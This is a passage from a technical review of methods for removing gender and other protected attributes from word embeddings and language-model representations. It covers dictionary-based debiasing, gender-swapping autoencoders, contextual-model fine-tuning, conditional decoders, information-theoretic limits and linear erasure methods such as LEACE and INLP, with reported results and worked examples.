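Later comparisons found that the dictionary method reduces gender bias less than other methods do. An and colleagues applied it to GloVe vectors and found that the association of career and family words with gender fell only from 1.74 to 1.68, while the association of maths and arts words with gender rose from 1.07 to 1.15. The gap in coreference resolution narrowed from 11.1 to 9.1 points, compared with 2.6 for Double-Hard Debias. In *Gender Bias in Meta-Embeddings*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) reported a mean gender effect size across four sets of vectors of 1.22 originally, 0.97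 with the dictionary method, 0.93 with hard debiasing and 0.91 with iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly finds a gender direction and removes it. The mean SimLex score rose from 44.1 to 47.2 with the dictionary method and barely changed with the other two.

### Are dictionaries unbiased?

An and colleagues checked the assumption against the Oxford online dictionary, using a list of 1,441 gendered words such as *man* and *she*. The definitions of 39 out of 40 stereotyped occupations contained none of these words. Of 379 words that do have a gender, such as *countrywoman*, 327 had definitions that contained at least one.

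WordNet is less neutral. One of its senses of *nurse* is a woman who looks after children, and it defines *homemaker* as a wife whose husband earns the family income. Several occupations were still close to the female side after debiasing, and Kaneko and Bollegala suspect that such definitions are the cause. Their method joins all the senses of a word, so the childcare sense of *nurse* also affects the vector for the hospital job. Using only the most frequent sense gave slightly worse SemBias scores overall.

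Bartl and Leavy (2022), in *Towards Lexical Gender Inference*, found similar cases when they labelled words as masculine, feminine or neutral by counting gendered words in definitions from WordNet, Merriam-Webster and Dictionary.com. A majority vote of the three labelled *nurse* and *soprano* feminine. *Crew* was labelled masculine, partly because WordNet describes the crew of a racing boat as a team of men. The opposite error can occur with *businessman*, which WordNet defines as a person engaged in business, so a method that relies on this definition would treat the word's real gender as bias.

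Even a neutral definition can produce a biased vector. If *care* leans female by 0.3, *sick* leans female by 0.1 and *trained* leans male by 0.1, their average leans female by 0.1, although none of them is a gendered word. An and colleagues call this a major flaw, because the method computes its supposedly neutral reference from the biased vectors. Their alternative, DD-GloVe, trains new word vectors from text, using definitions from the start, when the vectors are still random. It reduced the career and family association to 1.25 and the maths and arts association to 0.083, but it requires a full training run.

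Training on dictionary definitions doesn't guarantee neutral vectors either. In *Are We Consistently Biased?*, Lauscher and Glavaš (2019) tested Dict2Vec, an algorithm that learns from both Wikipedia and dictionary definitions. Its effect size for gender bias in maths and arts words was 1.48, compared with 1.16 to 1.30 for three algorithms that don't use dictionaries. They believe that the definitions spread existing biases between words with related meanings.

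### Swapping the gender part of the code

Shin and colleagues define gender through pairs of words, such as *waiter* and *waitress*, that should differ only in gender. Their autoencoder is siamese, which means the same encoder processes both words of a pair. Each word's code has 300 numbers, of which 295 form a meaning part m and 5 form a gender part g.

Four losses train this split. The first is the squared distance between the meaning parts of the two words in a pair. The second trains a classifier c to output 1 for masculine words and 0 for feminine ones, given the gender part. The third trains another network to predict the gender part from the meaning part, while gradient reversal trains the encoder to make that prediction fail. The fourth is the reconstruction error.

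After that, training leaves these networks fixed and adds one that turns g into an opposite gender part g′. It has two main losses:

L_mo = (c(g′) − (1 − c(g)))²

L_mi = ‖g′ − g‖²

If the classifier returns 0.2 for *nurse*, L_mo requires it to return 0.8 for the swapped version, while L_mi keeps the change as small as possible. The decoder turns (m, g) into x̂ and (m, g′) into x̂′, and the debiased vector is their midpoint, (x̂ + x̂′)/2. Words on the list of pairs keep their gender, so the method uses x̂ for them.

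In a toy version, each part of the code is a single number and the decoder simply puts the two together.

| Version of *nurse* | Gender part | Meaning part | Decoded vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0.8 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Swapped | −0.6 | 0.8 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Midpoint | | | (0, 0.8) |

The result depends on the encoder separating gender cleanly from meaning. If the encoder stores 0.4 of the female lean in the gender part and the other 0.2 in the meaning part, swapping changes the total from 0.6 to −0.4 + 0.2 = −0.2. The midpoint then still leans female by 0.2, the amount stored in the meaning part. The result also depends on the classifier. If it returns 0.5 for a word that leans female, the best swapped version is the original, so averaging removes nothing. On 53 pairs that Shin and colleagues kept out of training, the classifier correctly labeled 85% of the masculine words and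 89% of the feminine ones.

Swapping could also disturb a word's meaning, since the decoder was never trained on that combination of parts. Shin and colleagues therefore add a loss that aligns the shift from x̂ to x̂′ with v, the average difference between male and female words. This linear loss, −|v·(x̂ − x̂′)|, favors a large shift along v but doesn't directly penalize movement in other directions. A second version, kernel alignment, allows for differences that don't all lie along one line.

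### Results of gender swapping

The next table compares the two versions with earlier methods on the same GloVe vectors, using results reported by Shin and colleagues. The last three columns are effect sizes for associations with gender.

| Vectors | SemBias, stereotyped (%) | Career/family | Maths/arts | Science/arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 10.9 | 1.605 | 0.494 | 1.260 |
| Hard debiasing | 8.4 | 0.842 | −1.043 | −0.747 |
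| Gender-preserving | 8.2 | 1.567 | 0.966 | 1.253 |
| Swapping, linear alignment | 0.0 | −0.089 | −0.125 | 0.480 |
| Swapping, kernel alignment | 3.4 | 0.673 | 0.083 | −0.235 |

These reductions are much larger than those from gender-preserving debiasing. They also carried over to Spanish, where stereotyped answers fell from 17.4% to between 3.8% and 9.1%, and to Korean, where they fell from 7.5% to between 2.1% and 2.4%.

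The perfect SemBias score is limited evidence of debiasing, because linear alignment trains the shift to follow nearly the same *he*–*she* direction that the test uses. Kernel alignment did best on Gonen and Goldberg's clustering and neighbour tests, which don't depend on a single direction. Shin and colleagues did not report the classifier test.

Human judges saw a smaller advantage. Linear alignment scored 0.644 for lack of bias in analogies and kernel alignment scored 0.615, compared with 0.447 for the original vectors. A much simpler method, which subtracts a gender direction found from first names, scored 0.610. Its analogies also made slightly more sense than those from kernel alignment (0.761 against 0.744), though less than those from the original vectors (0.875).

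The clearest benefit of gender swapping is that other programs can still use the vectors well. In part-of-speech tagging, the F1 score fell by 0.1% with kernel alignment and 0.3% with linear alignment, compared with 2.9% for gender-preserving debiasing. A likely reason is that gender swapping uses the decoder's output as the final vectors, and the reconstruction error keeps that output in the original coordinates, whereas gender-preserving debiasing uses the encoder's code.

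### Contextual models without a decoder

BERT and similar language models compute a new vector for a word in every sentence and at every layer, so there is no fixed table of vectors to convert. Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, instead train the model itself further. They collect news sentences that contain either a gendered word, such as *she*, or a stereotyped word, such as *nurse*. At each layer i, they average the vectors of a gendered word a over its sentences to get v_i(a). The two losses are:

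L_i = Σ (v_i(a)·h_i(t))², for every gendered word a and stereotyped word t

L_reg = Σ ‖h_i(w) − h_i⁰(w)‖², for every word w in the sentences with gendered words

Here h_i is the current vector (hidden state) at layer i, and h_i⁰ is the vector from the original model. L_reg replaces the decoder in preserving information, and has a weight of 0.8, compared with 0.2 for L_i. It is stricter than a decoder because it also keeps the vectors close to their original coordinates. However, it applies only to the sentences with gendered words, so it doesn't directly preserve information in the sentences about nurses.

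L_i also targets more than gender, because it compares *nurse* with *she* and *he* separately, and those two words have much in common. In the two-dimensional example where *she* is (0.8, 0.6) and *he* is (−0.8, 0.6), neutralizing *nurse* from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1) lowers the loss only from 0.92 to 0.72. To reduce it further, training must remove content that both pronouns share, such as the fact that they refer to a person.

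The table shows the version that acts on individual words at all layers, which Kaneko and Bollegala found best overall. The bias columns give effect sizes from three sentence-based association tests, and utility is the average score on five language tasks. For the control, they drew the "gendered" and "stereotyped" words at random from the combined lists.

| Model | Bias before | Bias after | Utility before | Utility after | Utility, control |
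|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.04, 0.18, 0.81 | 0.68, −0.09, 0.60 | 75.8 | 74.9 | 75.9 |
| RoBERTa | 1.21, 1.34, 1.01 | 0.51, 0.15, 0.02 | 80.6 | 68.7 | 66.5 |
| ALBERT | 0.30, 0.48, 1.12 | 0.16, 0.02, 0.18 | 79.2 | 67.5 | 66.7 |

RoBERTa and ALBERT had the largest drops in bias, but they also lost about 12 points of utility despite the penalty on distance. The control lost slightly more, so the damage seems to come from the extra training and not from removing gender in particular.

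A second test gave BERT pairs of sentences such as "The nurse bought a car" and "The woman bought a car", where neither sentence implies or contradicts the other. The average probability of the correct answer, "neutral", rose from 82.3% to 87.8%. The control reached 85.8%, so 3.5 of the 5.5 percentage points gained did not depend on assigning the words to the right groups.

The effects of debiasing a model in this way may not last. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) found in *Debiasing isn't enough!* that debiased language models relearned social biases when they were trained further for particular tasks. Debiasing may also reduce performance more than standard benchmarks show, because the benchmarks may contain few of the words that debiasing changes most. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023) found in *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* that these benchmarks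 consistently underestimated the effect on performance.

### What each design needs and can miss

| Design | What the user supplies | Where gender can survive | What else can disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Definitions | Definitions that mention gender or use words whose vectors lean | Knowledge that definitions omit |
| Gender swapping | Pairs of gendered words | The meaning part, or words whose gender the classifier misses | The gender of words missing from the pairs |
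| Contextual | Gendered words, stereotyped words and sentences | Stereotyped words missing from the list | Content that gendered words share |

Gender swapping suits an attribute with two opposite values and many matched pairs of words. English has few such pairs for race or age, and when an attribute has five values, none of them has a single opposite. The dictionary method avoids this problem, and it did best on race and age in An and colleagues' tests. The association of European and African American names with pleasantness fell from 1.18 to 0.82, and the one for young and old people's names fell from 1.03 to 0.62. But a user can't restrict the dictionary method to removing only gender.

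## Setting up the decoder so that keeping and removing do not conflict

If a decoder can rebuild x exactly from the code z alone, then z reveals at least as much about gender as x does, because anyone who can predict gender from x can decode z and make the same prediction. Kaneko and Bollegala trained a decoder that receives only the code. With this design, the reconstruction and removal losses can reach zero together only if the removal loss does not measure some of the information that the decoder uses.

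### Shrinking the attribute instead of removing it

For example, suppose the first number of x is gender, +1 for female and −1 for male. The encoder multiplies it by a small factor a, and the decoder divides by a, so the reconstruction is perfect. The removal loss L_g, the squared inner product of the code with the gender direction v, falls to a² times its original value. When the procedure recalculates v after the epoch, v has also shrunk by the factor a, so the loss falls to a⁴ times its original value. With a = 0.1, the loss is one ten-thousandth of what it was, but the first number of the code is +0.1 or −0.1, and its sign still gives the gender.

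Keeping v fixed within an epoch therefore slows this process but does not prevent it. But the loophole probably does not explain Kaneko and Bollegala's released vectors, since those kept nearly all of their measurable lean towards *he* or *she*.

More general penalties can have the same weakness. Simai and colleagues use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures whether inputs with the same attribute value also tend to have similar codes. The similarity of two codes is typically exp(−‖z − z′‖²/σ²), where σ sets the scale. If the encoder multiplies all codes by a tiny factor a, every similarity approaches 1 regardless of the attribute values, and HSIC approaches 0 even though the mutual information does not change.

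To prevent this, Simai and colleagues scale each code to length 1 before computing HSIC and reset σ to the typical distance in each batch. Shrinking the whole code then gains nothing, but one coordinate can still shrink relative to the others. Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPER*, a method for face-recognition vectors, instead standardise every coordinate within a batch before their classifier reads it. This turns ±0.1 back into ±1. (A shrunken direction that runs diagonally across several coordinates would survive even this step.)

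### What noise in the code changes

Shrinking costs nothing because a decoder can rescale a small number almost as accurately as a large one. Random noise added to the code changes this. Let z = a·x + n, where x has mean 0 and variance 1 and the noise n has variance s. A decoder that multiplies z by k has an average squared error of (1 − ka)² + k²s. The best choice is k = a/(a² + s), and the error is then

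s/(a² + s)

If x is normally distributed, no other decoder does better. The table uses s = 0.01. Its last column assumes normally distributed noise and a gender coordinate that is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

| Factor a | Error without noise | Error with noise | Attacker accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.10 | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.50 | 84% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 54% |

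With noise, shrinking does remove information, so the reconstruction error rises. Moderate shrinking still achieves little, because at a = 0.3 the attacker is almost always right even though the penalty has dropped by at least 91%.

Dropout, which Kaneko and Bollegala used, doesn't discourage shrinking, because the decoder can still rescale any number that survives. Corrupting the input, as in the original denoising autoencoder, doesn't help either, because the encoder then shrinks the noise along with the signal. Adding noise to the code works only if something limits the code's size, since otherwise the encoder can use numbers so large that the noise has little effect. A variational autoencoder adds noise by drawing each code at random during training, around a mean that the encoder supplies, and limits the code's size with a penalty that keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution.

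The protection also disappears if users receive the mean without the noise. Öztürk and colleagues add noise only for the reconstruction during training and store the face vector without it, so they rely on other loss terms to remove the attribute.

### The error that removal forces on an ordinary decoder

Suppose now that the code really is independent of a binary attribute, so that women's and men's codes have the same distribution. A decoder that receives only the code must then produce the same average output, m, for both groups. But the original vectors have different averages, μ₁ and μ₀. The mean squared error in each group is at least the squared distance from m to that group's average. If the first group makes up a share p of the data, the total error is at least

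p‖μ₁ − m‖² + (1 − p)‖μ₀ − m‖²

This is smallest when m is the overall average, which gives a floor of

p(1 − p)‖μ₁ − μ₀‖²

This is why the error for *nurse* and *programmer* in the earlier two-dimensional example is 0.20, a quarter of their squared distance of 0.80.

In larger vectors, the floor on the error can be hard to notice. With equal groups and a distance of 2 between the averages, the floor is 0.25 × 4 = 1. If the vectors have 300 coordinates with variance 1 each, the total variance is 300, so removing gender completely need only lose 1/300 of it. An autoencoder that loses 1% of the variance has an error of 3, and we can't tell from that figure alone whether the loss includes gender. If the average error is below 1, the code cannot be independent of gender, but a higher error doesn't show that it is independent.

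An increase of 1 in the loss is still large enough to prevent removal, because with Kaneko and Bollegala's weights, L_g would have to fall by 10,000 to offset it.

The formula can also underestimate the reconstruction error that removal causes, because it uses only the averages. In the example of four equal clusters from the discussion of linear guardedness, women are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and men are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The two averages coincide, so the formula gives 0. But codes that are independent of gender have to be the same for women and men, and the best option is pairing neighbouring clusters, such as (1, 1) with (1, −1). The decoder then returns the midpoint (1, 0), with an error of 1.

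### Giving the decoder the attribute

A conditional decoder d(z, c) eliminates this floor because it can get gender from c, so removing gender from the code no longer makes reconstruction worse. Another part of the loss still has to enforce the removal, because the encoder could copy all of x into the code and the decoder could ignore c.

Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, do this by making all information in the code costly. They start from an identity for mutual information:

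I(z; c) = I(z; x) − I(z; x | c)

The left side is the leakage. The first term on the right is everything the code reveals about x, and the second is what it reveals about x to someone who already has c. For example, let x consist of a gender (1 bit) and, independently, one of 32 equally common professions (5 bits). A code that stores both leaks 6 − 5 = 1 bit, while one that stores only the profession leaks 5 − 5 = 0 bits. Moyer and colleagues therefore minimize the first term with a compression penalty on a noisy code and maximize the second through conditional reconstruction. Storing gender in the code increases the compression penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training discourages it without an attacker.

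On census records, an attacker guessed gender from the autoencoder's codes with 77.6% accuracy, compared with 88.2% and 88.8% for two earlier methods. Always guessing the larger group would have given 67.5%, so the codes still contained a good deal of information about gender. Accuracy on the main prediction task was 84.2%, matching the better of the two earlier methods.

Training a conditional decoder requires attribute labels, but the encoder needs only x, so later users don't have to supply the attribute to get a code. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) argues that conditional decoders can be hard to train in some domains, and that they nearly always need either complex models or the assumption that the features are independent given the code. It replaces the decoder with a contrastive estimate of the information. These problems are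 probably worse for raw images than for vectors of a few hundred numbers.

### What exact reconstruction guarantees

Simai and colleagues combine the conditional decoder with an explicit removal term:

L = average of ‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ·HSIC(z, C)

Their theory assumes that x = f(u, c), where u stands for everything in the vector other than the attribute. No one observes u. The function f never produces the same x from two different pairs (u, c), and u is statistically independent of C. Their main theorem is that, if the decoder rebuilds x exactly and z is independent of C, then

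I(x; z) = H(x | C) = H(u)

Here H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. The code therefore contains as much information as u does, and no other code that is computed from x and independent of C can contain more information about x. The proof, which Simai and colleagues give for discrete variables, is short:

1. The encoder computes z from x alone, so adding c to x reveals nothing more about z: I(x; z) = I(x, c; z).
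2. This information splits into I(c; z) + I(x; z | c). The first part is zero because the code is independent of the attribute.
3. The second part equals H(x | c) − H(x | z, c), which is the uncertainty about x before and after seeing the code, given the attribute.
4. If the decoder is exact, z and c together determine x, so H(x | z, c) = 0. What remains is H(x | c), the highest possible value, because entropy cannot be negative.
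5. For a fixed c, each u gives exactly one x, and u is independent of C, so H(x | c) = H(u).

In the example with 32 professions, x contains 6 bits and the best independent code contains 5. Step 3 also shows why conditional reconstruction is the right goal. As long as the code is independent of C, any information about x that the code lacks remains as uncertainty in the decoder's reconstruction.

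*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives the same upper limit, H(x | C), and examines when a code can reach it. To reach it, a deterministic encoder has to map each group's vectors one-to-one onto the same set of codes, so the vectors in the two groups must have the same probabilities, in any order. This is impossible if, for example, the two possible vectors for women have probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 and the two for men have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1.

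The paper concludes that the limit then cannot be reached, but a random encoder can reach it in this example with three codes that have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. One of the women's vectors always gets code 1, and the other gets code 2 or 3. The men's common vector gets code 1 or 2, and their rare vector always gets code 3. Both groups then have the same distribution of codes, and the code and the gender together identify the vector.

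Simai and colleagues' assumptions guarantee matching probabilities, because u has the same distribution in every group. They also imply that x reveals the attribute with certainty. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) develops a related theory in which the encoder first predicts the group from x and then applies a separate invertible map for that group. Saillenfest notes that real groups overlap, so some vectors go through the wrong map and the removal is not exact.

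### Information that other programs cannot use

The theorem concerns how much information the code contains, not how easily another program can use it. Suppose half the people of each gender are nurses and half are surgeons. An encoder could assign code 1 to female nurses and male surgeons, and code 2 to male nurses and female surgeons. The code is independent of gender, and a conditional decoder can rebuild x exactly. But a program that receives only the code can't tell nurses from surgeons.

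To exclude this case, Simai and colleagues also assume that any rearrangement of the values of u changes its distribution. They need this assumption for their results on changing an attribute. If 60% of each gender were nurses and 40% surgeons, the mixed-up code 1 would be more common among women and so would no longer be independent of gender. But the assumption fails easily for continuous data. A normal distribution, for example, stays the same when reflected about its mean. The theory then does not determine whether the encoder matches nurses with nurses, and in practice this depends on which solutions training tends to find.

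Saillenfest makes the same point about optimal removal in general, since infinitely many maps satisfy the conditions. He narrows the choice by favouring maps in which two vectors with the same code differ mainly by a shift from one group's average to the other's. He bases this preference on the observation that language models often represent concepts as directions.

### When the reconstruction is imperfect

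Real decoders always leave some error. Simai and colleagues therefore add a bound that requires a stable way of recovering u from x and c: changing x by a distance δ must change the recovered u by at most Lδ. If the average squared reconstruction error is at most ε, it is then possible to recover u with an average squared error of at most

L²ε

For ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.01 if L = 1 but 1 if L = 10, which is as bad as always guessing the mean of a coordinate with variance 1. For real vectors, no one knows L. If u takes finitely many values that are at least Δ apart, the chance of recovering the wrong one is at most 4L²ε/Δ². This bound is 4% when ε = 0.01, L = 1 and Δ = 1.

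This bound concerns only keeping information, and it holds even if the code leaks the attribute completely. There is no matching bound for removal, so a low HSIC in training does not guarantee low leakage. On real data, Simai and colleagues' independence tests still detected some dependence when the samples were large.

### When the attribute and the content overlap

The assumption that u is independent of C is unrealistic for most social attributes, as Simai and colleagues acknowledge. They tested it with simulated data in which u has three normally distributed coordinates. To create the attribute, they mixed the first coordinate, u₀, with random noise,

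score = α·u₀ + √(1 − α²)·noise

and divided the scores into four equally large classes. With α = 0, the attribute is unrelated to u, and with α = 1, u₀ determines it. A fixed function turned u and the class into a vector of 16 numbers. They trained a new autoencoder on 6,000 examples for each of nine values of α.

An attacker's accuracy stayed close to the chance level of 25% throughout. As α increased, u₀ gradually became harder to predict from the code, but the code still contained most of it up to α = 0.5. The other two coordinates of u remained almost perfectly predictable. The damage was therefore limited to the content that overlapped with the attribute.

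Simai and colleagues knew the true function, so they could also check the decoder's output when they gave it a different class. They compared it with the vector the same u would have produced in that class.

| α | Squared error after changing the class | Squared error without any change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 | 1.530 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 1.533 |
| 0.75 | 0.118 | 1.537 |
| 1 | 0.206 | 1.544 |

The error grew almost twentyfold, but a classifier assigned every changed vector to the intended class at all values of α. Classifying the changed vectors is therefore a much coarser test than comparing them with the correct vectors. The task is artificial at α = 1, because the required combinations of u and class never occur in the data.

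How much of u₀ is lost depends partly on whether the code's user also has the attribute. At α = 1, the attribute determines which quarter of its distribution u₀ lies in. A code could keep the rank of u₀ within that quarter, which is independent of the attribute, and a conditional decoder could combine the rank with the attribute to recover u₀ exactly. The rank alone would give little information about u₀. So good conditional reconstruction does not ensure that the code is useful to people who receive it without the attribute.

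### What no design can avoid

Sometimes the content to be kept completely determines the attribute. Öztürk and colleagues give the example of face recognition. If a stored vector identifies a person, and each person has one recorded gender, the vector also identifies the gender. Removing gender from the vector therefore has to make recognition less accurate.

With partial overlap, the loss is smaller, and Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, calculate it. Let Y be a yes-or-no target, such as whether someone is a nurse, and let Δ be the difference between the two groups' rates of "yes". If x determines both Y and a binary C, the most information about Y that a code independent of C can hold is

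H(Y) − Δ·H(C)

Suppose a data set has equal numbers of women and men, and 60% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses. A code that is independent of gender has to match women with men. It can match 20% of each group as nurses and 40% as other professions, but in the remaining 40% the women are nurses and the men are not. For these people, using the code to guess who is a nurse is no better than flipping a coin. The best possible accuracy in identifying nurses falls from 100% to 80%, and the information about Y falls from 0.97 to 0.57 bits.

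At the opposite extreme, a code that keeps Y completely must leak at least I(C; Y), which is 0.12 bits here. An attacker who guesses "woman" for every nurse and "man" for everyone else is right 70% of the time. The choice of decoder cannot change the limit at either extreme.

For numerical targets, the limits depend on the correlation ρ between Y and C. If C cannot be predicted from the code, the code can explain at most 1 − ρ² of the variance of Y, which is 75% when ρ = 0.5. For the same ρ, Zhao and colleagues' formula gives a limit of 83% if 1% of the variance of C remains predictable, 91% if 5% does, and 100% if 25% does. Normally distributed data can reach these upper bounds. Removing the last few per cent of leakage therefore lowers the limit far more per percentage point than removing the rest.

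*Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (2019) gives a related bound that does not depend on how common each group is. This is useful when one group is rare, because the mutual information between C and Y is then close to zero even if the groups differ greatly.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* gives a similar bound for when the aim is to keep x as a whole. A code that holds more than H(x | C) bits must leak at least the excess. In the example with 32 professions, a code with 5.5 bits leaks at least 0.5 bits.

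An autoencoder trained without task labels can't favour the content that a later task needs. *Trustworthy Representation Learning via Information Funnels and Bottlenecks* (2022) warns that if the target and the attribute are correlated, removing the attribute can also remove all the information relevant to the target. Better data can sometimes help if the correlation is peculiar to the training set. In *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations*, Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) consider labelled data in which the attribute and the target are nearly indistinguishable. They train the encoder on a second, more representative data set, which needs labels for the attribute but not for the target.

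Removing one attribute also leaves others exposed. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) proves that a code useful for one task must reveal something beyond the answer to that task, provided the answer is always at least slightly uncertain given x. If a code raises accuracy on the task from 50% to 80%, a factor of 1.6, then there is some other attribute that an attacker with the code can guess better than an attacker with only the answer, by about the same factor or more. That attribute may not matter to anyone, and the theorem does not rule out removing a particular one such as gender. But a conditional autoencoder is meant to preserve everything except C, so users should expect it to preserve other sensitive attributes too.

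### Releasing the code or a neutral reconstruction

After training, users can receive either the code z, which their programs must be retrained to use, or a reconstruction d(z, c₀) in the original coordinates. The reconstruction uses the same value c₀ for everyone, so it can't leak more about the attribute than the code does. Decoding with each person's true value would put the attribute back. Even with a constant c₀, decoding can reverse any shrinking of the attribute in the code. For example, a gender coordinate that is only ±0.1 in the code may return to ±1 in the reconstruction, where it again affects distances between vectors.

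Kehrenberg and colleagues represent the attribute by a vector with a single 1 during training, then set c₀ to all zeros, a step they call null-sampling. For voices, other researchers set c₀ to 0.5, halfway between the values for the two sexes. The decoder never receives such values in training, so it has to extrapolate. Setting c₀ to one group's value for everyone avoids this. When Simai and colleagues did so with biographies, accuracy in predicting professions fell by only about 0.6 points.

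Reconstructions are also easier for people to inspect. When Kehrenberg and colleagues removed gender from photographs of celebrities, they could see that skin tone sometimes changed too, because the two attributes were correlated in the data. This side effect would have been much harder to notice in a code.

Any reconstruction error ends up in the released vector. Kehrenberg and colleagues reduce this problem with an invertible network, whose decoder is the exact inverse of the encoder. Training moves the attribute into one part of the code, and they set that part to zero before decoding. With ordinary autoencoders, the error can be serious. When Simai and colleagues replaced a language model's internal states at every step with reconstructions from a 512-number code, the generated text became unusable, even when they left the attribute unchanged.

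## Choosing how to suppress the attribute

A conditional decoder lets training remove the attribute without damaging the reconstruction, but another part of the method has to remove it. Some uses don't need an autoencoder, because a single formula can remove all the information a linear model could use to predict the attribute.

### Linear erasure with a formula

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) applies the same formula to every vector. It gives all groups the same average vector, which guarantees linear guardedness, and moves the vectors as little as possible. If μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix, the formula is

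r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here W = Σ^(−1/2) whitens the data, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. P projects onto the directions in which the whitened data covary with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. *LEACE* proves that no linear map, with or without a constant shift, reaches linear guardedness with a smaller mean squared change.

For two groups, the formula becomes simpler. Let δ be the difference between the group averages and let w = Σ⁻¹δ. Then

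r(x) = x − δ · (w·(x − μ)) / (w·δ)

LEACE measures the attribute along w but subtracts it along δ, whereas hard debiasing uses one direction for both.

For example, let the first coordinate x₁ and the attribute C independently be +1 or −1, and let the second coordinate be their sum, x₂ = x₁ + C. The group averages differ only in the second coordinate, so the simplest remedy is to set that coordinate to zero. LEACE instead computes x₂ − x₁, which equals C, and subtracts it from the second coordinate.

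| Vector | C | Second coordinate set to zero | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | +1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Mean squared change | | 2 | 1 |

Both methods remove C completely here and keep x₁, so a program retrained on either output would do equally well. The smaller change helps programs that are not retrained. This change also equals p(1 − p)‖μ₁ − μ₀‖², the minimum error for a decoder that doesn't receive the attribute. LEACE does not always reach this minimum. A variant, Oracle LEACE, does so by shifting each group's average to the overall average, but users must know the attribute of every vector they treat.

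Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), an older method, trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the direction that the classifier uses, and repeats. In the example, the first classifier uses x₂ − x₁. Removing that direction leaves the vectors on a line, at 1.5 and −0.5 for C = +1 and at 0.5 and −1.5 for C = −1. Linear guardedness requires removing the direction that separates the averages, but INLP removed the one that best predicts the attribute, so the averages still differ. A second round removes the remaining direction, which makes all four vectors identical.

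The difference is large on real data too. *LEACE* compares how well the methods remove 18 parts of speech from BERT vectors. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left classifiers able to predict the part of speech more accurately than by guessing the most common class.

LEACE can estimate Σ from unlabelled vectors and needs labels only for the group averages, but estimating those averages accurately can still take a fair number of labels. With 300 coordinates of variance 1, the expected squared error in δ is 300 × (1/n₁ + 1/n₀), where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of labelled examples in the two groups. This error is 0.6 with 1,000 examples per group but 6 with 100, which would exceed a true squared distance of 4 between the averages. The guarantee holds exactly only on the data used to fit the formula, and nonlinear attackers may still recover the attribute.

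### When the attribute is correlated with the task

Removing gender from BERT vectors of short biographies with LEACE lowered accuracy in predicting professions from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognized their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158.

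*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the attribute is correlated with the task, average vectors can be equal across attribute groups both overall and within each task group only if the vectors lose all linear information about the task. Suppose 60% of women and 20% of men are nurses, and a linear score averages *a* for nurses of either gender and *b* for everyone else. Women then average 0.6*a* + 0.4*b* and men average 0.2*a* + 0.8*b*, a difference of 0.4(*a* − *b*). LEACE forces this difference to zero. Either *a* = *b* and the score no longer identifies nurses, or the average score must differ between women and men in the same profession, so someone who knows a person's profession can use the score to guess their gender.

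Task-conditional LEACE, an alternative from He and colleagues, equalizes the average vectors across attribute values within each task group. It suits vectors whose recipients are allowed to learn the task label, because that label still reveals something about the attribute. In their tests on chest X-rays, the task was detecting a collapsed lung and the attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube. The method recovered most of the linear task performance that LEACE had lost, while leakage within task groups stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's. Fitting it requires examples labeled for both the task and the attribute.

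### Penalizing a direction or a difference in averages

The simplest removal term for autoencoders is the original recipe's L_g = Σ (v·z)², which needs only a direction v and one inner product per example. It misses any part of the attribute that lies in other directions, and it also removes variation along v that is unrelated to the attribute, as setting x₂ to zero does in the example above.

If each training vector has an attribute label, a better choice is to penalize the squared distance between the groups' average codes, ‖z̄₁ − z̄₀‖². When this distance is zero, the codes are linearly guarded. In practice some difference remains, which LEACE can remove from the finished codes. Like L_g, this penalty falls when the encoder shrinks the attribute, and it does not address nonlinear leakage.

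### Training against a classifier

To catch nonlinear leakage, many methods train a classifier q alongside the autoencoder. The classifier predicts the attribute from the code, and the encoder is trained to make those predictions worse:

- The classifier minimizes L_c = −average of log q(C | z).
- The encoder and decoder minimize L_r − λL_c.

A gradient reversal layer trains the classifier to predict the attribute and the encoder to make that prediction harder, both in one step. It passes the code to the classifier unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on its way back to the encoder.

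The classifier's loss L_c (its cross-entropy) gives a lower bound on the leakage:

I(z; C) ≥ H(C) − L_c

The two sides are equal if the classifier outputs the true probabilities. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (2019) shows that this training is then equivalent to minimizing the mutual information. Otherwise, training only reduces a lower bound on the mutual information, and the actual leakage may not decrease.

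Suppose the code contains one gender coordinate, +1 for women and −1 for men, and the classifier has learned that positive means female. The encoder can make every prediction wrong by flipping the sign. The classifier then learns the new rule, the encoder flips the sign back, and the cycle repeats without removing any information from the code.

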